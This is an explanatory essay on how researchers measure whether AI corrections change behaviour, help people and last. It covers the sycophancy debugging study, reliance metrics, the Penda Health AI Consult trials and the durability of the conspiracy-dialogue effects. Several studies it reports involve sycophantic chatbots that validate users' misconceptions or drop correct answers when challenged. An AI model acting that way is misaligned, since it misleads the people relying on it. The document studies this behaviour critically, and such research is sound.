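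This matters for corrections because they often consist mainly of facts. Researchers might test two explanations of why antibiotics don't cure colds, for example. If they measured only belief, they might choose the more convincing explanation and overlook the one that led people to take fewer antibiotics for colds.

However, the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of such a mismatch than they seem. With only 15 versions, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79, so both experiments are compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship. Random error in the estimates also makes a real correlation look weaker. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the versions in the first experiment, each version had about 430 people, and chance could have shifted its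 signing rate by nearly 5 points in either direction.

The correlations also compare versions of the conversation rather than individuals. Within every version, people who became more supportive may have been more likely to sign, but the correlation across versions could still be close to zero if some versions increased support while others prompted existing supporters to sign.

There is some evidence that this happened. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on signing among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Someone who needs a correction is more like an opponent, because she starts out believing the opposite of what the assistant tells her. She may have to change her mind before she acts, even if many of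 the people who signed petitions did not.

The task was also political advocacy. Signing a petition does not correct an error, so a truth-signed score would have had nothing to measure. Signing took little effort, and the researchers had paid participants to have the conversation. They caution that the results might not extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as vaccination or dieting. Belief would matter more there if people need much stronger reasons to do something expensive or unpleasant, as they may. But obstacles such as cost and habit could also stop people who are fully convinced, which would make belief matter less.

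In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with a control group, people who talked with an AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while those who talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 points more. This too was a small act of generosity, and the donors had no mistaken belief to correct.

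A closer test for corrections would start with people who hold a mistaken belief that affects something they are about to do. Researchers would give them many different versions of the correction, then measure what they believed and what they did. Until someone has done this, belief change is reasonable evidence that a correction might lead to action, but a poor basis for deciding which of two assistants would lead to more action.

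### Finished work

When a correction concerns a task that produces something, researchers can grade the result. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs that trained a model to sort data into two categories. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it.

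The students worked on one program with a chatbot that tended to validate their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The researchers varied the order of the chatbots and the program paired with each. This *within-subjects design* compares each student's results under both conditions, so differences in skill between students affect the outcome less and the experiment needs fewer people.

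Students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot. The researchers scored each finished program by how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

relative improvement = (F1 after − F1 before) ÷ (best F1 − F1 before)

*F1* measures how well a model detects the target cases without raising false alarms. Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the validating one; the latter was not significantly different from zero. The test that Bo and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points for the gap. The corrective chatbot was clearly better, but with 24 students the size of its advantage is uncertain.

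When the researchers asked students how the two chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 (71%) did not describe anything related to sycophancy. Twelve had noticed no difference, and five mentioned other things, such as formatting or tone. Students rated the chatbots as similarly helpful and reliable, but thought they had improved the program more with the corrective one. Some attributed this difference to their own questions. One student blamed their poor results with the validating chatbot on having asked it uninformed questions.

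Counting correct beliefs would also have missed much of the difference between the chatbots. Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot made them more confident in the right direction, but the number of statements they got right did not differ significantly between chatbots.

One student believed that because a model had only six input variables, it could not be *overfitting*, which means fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The corrective chatbot explained, correctly, that this was wrong. The student dismissed the explanation, left the suggested fix out of the program, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of the disagreement. A rater who saw only the chatbot's response would have had no reason to give it a low score.

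The corrective chatbot was more willing to object than the validating one, and it also gave better advice. When the researchers tested both on questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge rated the corrective chatbot as more accurate 68% of the time and the validating one 23% of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hearing "you are wrong" from the effect of then receiving the right answer. The corrective chatbot also had help that an ordinary assistant would lack, because a separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the student's chatbot. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so students might have done better or worse alone than with the validating one.

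Knowing that an idea is wrong doesn't always lead people to the right one. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and between rounds an AI gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule. The researchers told the AI to choose sequences in different ways:

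| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions about which sequences to choose | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "goes up by 2" might see 2-8-14 from an AI that contradicted guesses and 8-10-12 from one that confirmed them. People whose guesses were contradicted did not discover the rule significantly more often than people whose guesses were confirmed. One reason may be that the researchers counted only "even numbers" as correct. A participant who saw 2-8-14 and changed her guess to "even numbers that go up" had acted on the evidence and moved closer to the rule, but she scored the same as someone who never changed her guess. A measure based on finished work can miss such partial progress. Still, it showed that very few people who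 used the AI without special instructions found the rule, a problem that confidence ratings would have hidden because these people became more confident.

Finished work can also look much the same whatever the assistant does. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and the other to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft, received feedback from an AI at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. The AI had four versions, ranging from one that put accuracy ahead of agreement to one that did the opposite.

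In a text-only evaluation, a simulated user repeatedly challenged these versions' answers to factual questions. The version that prioritised accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, and the most agreeable version 8.7% of the time. But when another AI model graded the finished emails from 0 to 5, the grades did not differ significantly between versions. People did lengthen their drafts more after feedback from the accuracy-focused version than from a mildly agreeable one.

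The sycophancy may not have mattered much for a short complaint, since an agreeable assistant can still point out a missing order number. The grades may also have been too coarse to detect small improvements. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Sycophancy could make a much larger difference in the debugging task, because the programs contained known errors and students looked for the wrong ones when the assistant validated a misconception.

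### Appropriate reliance

In the debugging experiment, students relied on the two chatbots to a similar extent, but they spent more of their time following bad advice (*over-reliance*) with the validating chatbot and more of it following good advice with the corrective one. To judge whether an assistant helps people, researchers therefore need to know who was right as well as how often people yield to it.

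This is why researchers try to measure *appropriate reliance*. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, it requires people both to tell good advice from bad and to act on the difference. There are four possible situations:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | They agree, so there is nothing to yield to | Holding firm is appropriate; yielding is over-reliance |
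| User is wrong | Yielding is appropriate; holding firm is *under-reliance* | They share an error, or yielding replaces one error with another |

Whether reliance is appropriate depends mainly on what happens when the user is right and the AI is wrong, or the reverse. When they agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the user relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Researchers also need to know what the user thought before seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this requirement in its account of reliance, partly so that researchers can compare the final decision with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone. If a researcher first asks for a programmer's view after he has read the assistant's objection, his agreement might mean that he yielded or that he had spotted the bug himself.

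*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses separate rates for the two informative situations:

relative AI reliance = wrong users who yield to a right AI ÷ all wrong users who face a right AI

relative self-reliance = right users who hold firm against a wrong AI ÷ all right users who face a wrong AI

Both are 100% if people yield exactly when they should. A third measure, the *switch fraction*, is the share of all disagreements in which the user yields, regardless of who was right.

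Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to check an answer to a yes-or-no question, and 40 of them are wrong. Assistant A objects to 36 of the people who are wrong and, by mistake, to 6 of the 60 who are right. Half of the people who receive an objection yield. Assistant B also objects to 36 of the people who are wrong, but it mistakenly objects to 18 who are right. Its manner is more persuasive, and 80% of people yield. On average, the results would be:

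| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to people who are wrong | 36 | 36 |
| Objections to people who are right | 6 | 18 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 18 | 28.8 |
| Right answers broken | 3 | 14.4 |
| Net gain in right answers | 15 | 14.4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 20% |

Assistant B changes about twice as many answers as Assistant A (43.2 compared with 21), but its users end up with slightly fewer right answers. Researchers who judged the assistants by how often people yielded, or by how many errors people fixed, would choose Assistant B. But its extra persuasiveness did not increase the net gain in right answers, because it also made people more likely to accept its mistaken objections.

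The two reliance rates leave out the four people who were wrong but received no objection. An assistant that objected only to the most obvious errors could have a high rate of relative AI reliance while leaving most of its users' mistakes uncorrected. Researchers therefore need to report how many errors the assistant missed as well as how people responded to its objections.

Both assistants' users yield to mistaken objections as often as to correct ones, so neither group shows appropriate reliance. If Assistant A's users yielded to 80% of its correct objections and only 20% of its mistaken ones, it would fix 28.8 answers and break 1.2. The net gain would rise from 15 to 27.6 without any change in how often the assistant was right. An assistant might help users tell correct objections from mistaken ones by giving reasons they can check or by indicating how sure it is.

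The net gain gives a broken answer the same weight as a fixed one, which is often unrealistic. If breaking a right answer did twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one did good, Assistant A would score 18 − 6 = 12 and Assistant B would score 28.8 − 28.8 = 0. With antibiotics, the imbalance could be far larger. A person who takes leftover pills for a cold risks a rash or a few days of diarrhoea, but someone with bacterial pneumonia who stops taking prescribed antibiotics because an assistant mistook the illness for a cold could die.

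## Whether following the correction helps

Following a correction doesn't guarantee its intended *benefit*, such as a patient's recovery. Two studies in Kenya measured both follow-through and benefit for an AI tool designed to raise objections.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training, rather than a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into the software in which officers write their notes. Whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns one of three flags:

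- A green tick means that the model has no concerns.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical problem, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

The officer makes the final decision whatever the colour. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case where a blood test indicated anaemia, but the officer had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnoses.

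### The "left in red" rate

AI Consult reviews the notes again after each change, so Penda's ordinary records contain a measure of follow-through. If an officer fixes the problem behind a red flag, the next flag will probably be yellow or green. If she acknowledges the alert and carries on, the flag stays red. Penda tracks the *left in red* rate:

left in red = visits where the final flag in any category is red ÷ all visits

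The categories are parts of the visit, such as the diagnosis and the treatment.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers. For the other half, the tool ran in *shadow mode*, recording its flags without showing them. Some red flags cleared even in the shadow group, where the first flag was red in 45% to 50% of visits but the final flag was red in only about 40%. Counting every cleared flag as follow-through would therefore have credited AI Consult with changes that officers were making anyway.

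At first, the "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts often ignored them. Penda then began coaching officers and showing them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult but stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so the coaching may not account for the whole drop.

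A flag can stay red because the officer never read the alert, or because she had a good reason to overrule it. One officer complained of red flags for prescribing injections, even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medication down. An officer might also clear a flag by writing more in the notes without treating the patient any differently. The rate of red flags can also fall without anyone following an alert, if officers learn to avoid the problem. The share of visits that started with a red flag fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, which is a good result but doesn't measure whether they followed alerts.

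To test whether the flags meant anything, Korom and colleagues compared them with physicians' ratings of the same visits.

| Final flag for that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were more common where the flag was more severe. Still, the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green for treatment, and found no treatment error in about a third of those that ended red. The flag's colour had no clear relationship with errors in the choice of diagnostic tests.

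### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues report data from 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. After the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than officers without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

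In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Penda had reviewed the red alerts from that month and found them generally good. The alerts would therefore have passed an evaluation of their text alone while they were making little difference.

The physicians rated the officers' notes and did not see the patients, so they couldn't tell an examination that an officer skipped from one she carried out but didn't record. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 12.7% according to the physicians. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, and the officers had been revising their notes in response to another OpenAI model. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger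 reduction may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

OpenAI funded this study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees were co-authors. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much its involvement could have influenced the results, but an independent test is still needed.

The study was less informative about patients' recovery. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officers had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

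Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of benefit. Of the patients given an inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A correction that stops an officer from prescribing needless antibiotics might therefore lead the patient to try another pharmacy, and researchers who treated that as a bad outcome would count the correction as a failure.

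### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of patient outcomes, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, and randomly assigned officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult. In this design, called a *cluster-randomised trial*, each officer's patients form a cluster. If officers had switched between working with and without the tool, what they learned from an alert about one patient could have affected how they treated the next.

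The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians first rated 1,000 red alerts. They judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They were neutral about the rest.

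Most of the alerts were sound, but officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision to follow or overrule the alert was justified in only 28.4% of cases, which is close to a judgement of appropriate reliance.

That figure looks low, given that officers followed at least some of the advice more than three-quarters of the time. It makes sense if the panel usually disapproved when officers followed only part of good advice. The panel approved of 91.8% of the alerts, and officers did not fully follow 80.5%, so at least 72.3% of the alerts gave good advice that officers did not fully follow. The panel judged almost the same share of decisions, 71.6%, to be unjustified.

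These figures have no control group, so they don't show how many officers would have made the same changes without an alert.

The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans written by officers with AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues express the difference as an *odds ratio*, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans (1.25 to 2.34). The panel, like the physicians in the earlier study, was judging what officers had written, though NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the result as better clinical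 decision-making.

Specific actions changed less. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics from officers with AI Consult and 79% from officers without it. The panel considered the antibiotic decision correct in 42% and 46% of these cases, respectively. With only 315 such patients, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

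The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and panel members judged the reported events without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI Consult, but the result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) comes from this adjusted estimate. In the raw count, the AI Consult group had eight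 more failures.

### Why the adjusted ratio points the other way

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is:

(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

Adjusting for clinic can reverse the direction of the estimated effect if one group has a larger share of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. In the following hypothetical example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
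|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.80%) |

The combined figures make the tool look slightly harmful because officers with the tool saw more of the sicker patients. Comparing officers within each clinic removes this imbalance and reverses the result, an effect known as *Simpson's paradox*.

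Some of the trial's clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with AI Consult and 401 saw officers without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. Randomly assigning 103 officers doesn't guarantee equal numbers of patients in both groups at each clinic, particularly when some officers see more patients than others. If failure was more common at clinics where AI Consult officers saw most of the patients, this would explain the reversal.

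The adjusted ratio is therefore the fairer comparison, but it isn't conclusive. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. More patients were also lost to follow-up in the AI Consult group (61) than in the control group (29). These losses are small relative to the more than 9,000 patients, but not relative to the total of 196 treatment failures.

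### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A smaller improvement requires many more patients. For an ordinary trial that randomly assigns individuals, the approximate number needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in the two groups, and 7.84 is the value that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% takes about 17,300, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

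Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information than in an ordinary trial. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5, which would bring the total for the smaller improvement to about 52,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided not to, partly because of the cost.

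One would also expect only a modest benefit from a tool that prevents errors in primary care, because many patients recover even after a mistake. The 2025 study's estimate of one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits is about 72 fewer per 1,000. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients and reduce the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.6%. The trial would probably not have detected an improvement of that size.

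The trial's result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a worthwhile one is possible. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Personal advice and well-being

A null result is more informative when the estimate is precise. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. The control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model.

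About 95% of participants completed a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. Around 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies. Participants reported following advice more than 60% of the time even when it concerned serious problems or had high stakes.

The researchers combined several questionnaires on mood, mental health and life satisfaction into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 points lower than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Any lasting advantage from discussing a personal issue was therefore probably very small.

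People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who said they had not. But this was also true in the control group, and the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to follow advice. People motivated to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better a few weeks later. Participants may also have misreported what they did.

This trial tested advice in general, not correction. Most participants may not have made a mistake for the AI to point out, and someone with a serious misconception might have more to gain. The control group also had a pleasant conversation, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being is also a broad outcome, and advice might help someone write a better job application without making her measurably happier.

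### Whether benefit is the right test

The argument for measuring benefit is that following a correction has no value in itself. The panel in the Kenyan trial considered 4.2% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but following one of them would still improve an officer's "left in red" rate. Ranking officers by that rate might encourage them to follow alerts they should overrule. Measuring patients' health can also reveal harms that nobody thought to look for in the notes. In the 2025 study, for example, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, which could mean longer waits for other patients. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

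However, a patient's health also depends on whether the officer acts on the correction, the patient takes the treatment, and the treatment works. In the Kenyan trial, officers from both groups worked in the same clinics, so those without AI Consult could have learned from colleagues who had it. One officer in the earlier study said that better notes among AI Consult users had influenced people who didn't use it. Such learning would help patients in both groups but make the tool look less effective.

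Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow flag advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the flag, she says, she would have sent him home. If his cold had cleared up and nobody had found the defect within 14 days, a trial like the one at Penda would not have counted the visit as a treatment failure.

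A study that finds no benefit therefore doesn't show that the correction failed. Researchers can learn more by measuring separately whether the correction was sound, whether people followed it, and whether following it helped. At Penda, most of the alerts were sound but officers rarely followed them in full, which suggests that getting officers to follow the alerts would help patients more than making the alerts slightly more accurate.

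How much researchers need to measure benefit depends on what they already know about the recommended action. The 2025 study's safety reports include an infant with low oxygen levels who died after AI Consult had issued red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts. Doctors already know that such an infant needs oxygen, so researchers can judge whether the alert works by recording whether officers give oxygen after it. There is no comparable evidence that following a chatbot's advice about a career or a relationship makes people better off, so researchers have to measure the benefit itself.

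## Durability: measuring again weeks later

A correction often has to last before it does any good. The woman with the leftover antibiotics may not catch another cold for months, and if she has returned to her old belief by then, she will probably take the pills. *Durability* is the share of a correction's immediate effect that remains at a later measurement:

durability = (effect against the control group, later) ÷ (effect against the control group, immediately after)

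If a correction lowers belief by 20 points relative to the control group on the day it is given, and the effect has shrunk to 10 points four weeks later, its durability at four weeks is 50%. Measuring both effects requires a control group, because regression to the mean can lower belief by the follow-up even without a correction.

A correction can be durable and still have too small an effect to be useful. A leaflet that lowers belief by 3 points and keeps 90% of that effect leaves a difference of 2.7 points, while the correction above leaves a difference of 10. The durability ratio is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error in the estimate of the later effect.

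Some studies, including the trial of personal advice, measure people only once more after the first session. A single follow-up can't reveal how an effect faded. In this hypothetical example, all three corrections have a durability of 50% at four weeks:

| What happens | Just after | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect halves every four weeks | 20 points | 16.8 | 10 | 2.5 |
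| Half of the effect disappears within days and the rest stays | 20 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The effect holds until a popular video repeats the false claim in week 3 | 20 points | 20 | 10 | Depends on what people hear next |

Researchers could tell these apart by also measuring belief in weeks 1 and 12. They would also need to look at each person's results, because average retention of 50% could mean that everyone kept half of the change, or that half of the people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

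Relapse after new exposure is especially hard to detect. If the corrected group and the control group both watch a video that repeats the false claim, belief may rise in both. The difference between the groups could then stay the same even as corrected people return to the false claim. Researchers could test for relapse by randomly assigning some participants to see the claim again before the follow-up. New exposure could matter a great deal, since Costello and colleagues found that an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. Debriefing participants before the follow-up can also change the result, depending on what researchers tell them.

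### Forgetting a correction and going back on it

The woman with the cold might forget what the assistant told her, or she might remember it and still return to her old belief, perhaps because a friend swears that antibiotics cured his cold.

Psychologists have studied both. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people who remembered the correction still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. This is called the *continued influence effect*. One explanation is that the correction left readers without a cause for the fire. When the reports supplied another cause, people relied less on the false one. An assistant might also supply another cause by telling the woman that her last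 cold cleared up by itself, which explains why the pills seemed to work.

A claim people have heard many times feels familiar, and people tend to treat familiarity as a sign of truth. If the memory of a correction fades faster than this familiarity, they may recognise the claim without recalling that it was false.

To find out whether people returned to their old belief because they forgot the correction, researchers can ask them at the follow-up what the assistant said as well as what they now believe. But people who remember a correction may have been more interested in it from the start. A better test is to remind a randomly chosen half of the corrected group before they rate their belief. If the reminder restores the effect, forgetting was probably part of the problem. If it changes nothing, people probably had other reasons. People can also forget an argument and keep its conclusion,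 so poor recall doesn't always mean the correction failed.

The effects of corrections written by people often fade quickly. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested fact-checks in eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. Their article reported that 66% of the effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −7% to 76%, so the data no longer support the claim that the effect was detectable after two weeks. The original figures were wrong partly because a copying error in the analysis code made it use answers from the wrong survey.

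If the effect had kept shrinking at the rate of the first week, about 24% of it would have remained after two weeks. The interval is too wide to distinguish this from an effect that levelled off at 49%. These figures are averages, and the effect varied by topic. Only one of the six topics in the later survey still had a clear effect, and that effect had barely faded.

### The 2024 conspiracy experiments

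Given this background, the best-known result on AI corrections was surprising. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. As in the antisemitism experiment, participants explained what they believed and why, then rated an AI's summary of the theory from 0 to 100. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

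In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss the theory with the same model, which had instructions to argue against it. The model received each person's reasons and rating, so it could respond to the evidence that person found convincing. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

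Belief fell by 21.4% in the corrected group and by 1.0% in the control group. After adjusting for the first rating, the researchers estimated the effect at 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the corrected group, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, which asked about conspiracy theories less directly, the effect was 12.3 points. Across both experiments, the effect was smaller among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points, but still statistically significant.

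The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation at either point. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. Even if belief had risen by 2.3 points, the top of that interval, about 86% of the original effect would have remained, provided that belief in the control group had not changed.

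The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. For the theories that participants already believed, ratings fell 6.1 points more in the corrected group than in the control group. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points, about 88% of the original effect, although the interval around the later figure runs from 2.3 to 8.4 points.

Ethan Porter, one of Coppock's co-authors on the fact-checking study, told Science's *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024) that the correction stood out because it "worked so well for so long". Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest it lasted because participants thought seriously about the arguments, but their experiment didn't test this. The AI conversations were also longer and more personal than a typical fact-check, and the participants were all believers, so the two studies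 differ in too many ways to show why one effect lasted longer.

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* later reported that the paper's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. In the data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. They still report that the fall in belief lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version.

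The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Later work, such as *Just the facts*, has explained more about why belief falls during the conversation than about how long the fall lasts. Rabb and colleagues found 49% durability after about a month in the antisemitism experiment, so the 2024 result should not be assumed to be typical. The two-month figure comes from one group of 529 people, and the researchers never followed up the second experiment.

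### When people don't come back

Those 529 people were the ones who returned for the follow-up. Losing participants before then (*attrition*) can make a correction look more durable than it is.

Suppose 100 people receive a correction and 60 of them return four weeks later. On average, these 60 believe the truth 16 points more strongly than they did before the correction. If the missing 40 kept nothing, the true average gain is:

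(60 × 16 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100 = 9.6 points

If the initial gain was 20 points and the control group didn't change, durability falls from 80% among those who returned to 48% in the whole group. The result therefore depends as much on the assumption about the people who didn't return as on the answers the researchers collected.

Researchers can express this uncertainty with *bounds*, the lowest and highest averages that the missing answers allow. Without assumptions about the missing people, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. If each missing person could have moved up to 100 points in either direction, the average gain could be anywhere from −30.4 to 49.6. If the missing people gained no more than those who returned and ended no worse than they started, the average gain is between 9.6 and 16.

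Costello and colleagues ran a version of this test on the 2024 data, assuming that people who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. The effect was still 12.7 points. That analysis treated 14% of participants as missing, but the paper reports dropout at two months of 32% in the corrected group and 31% in the control group. If 32% of the corrected group kept nothing and the others kept the full 16.8 points, the effect would be about 11.4 points, which is still large but only 68% of the original.

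Attrition is a greater threat when the correction itself causes it. If the most stubborn people leave because they dislike being contradicted, those who remain in the corrected group will be more open-minded than those in the control group. Researchers therefore compare dropout rates between groups. Similar rates are reassuring, but they don't prove that similar people left, since stubborn people might leave one group and bored people the other.

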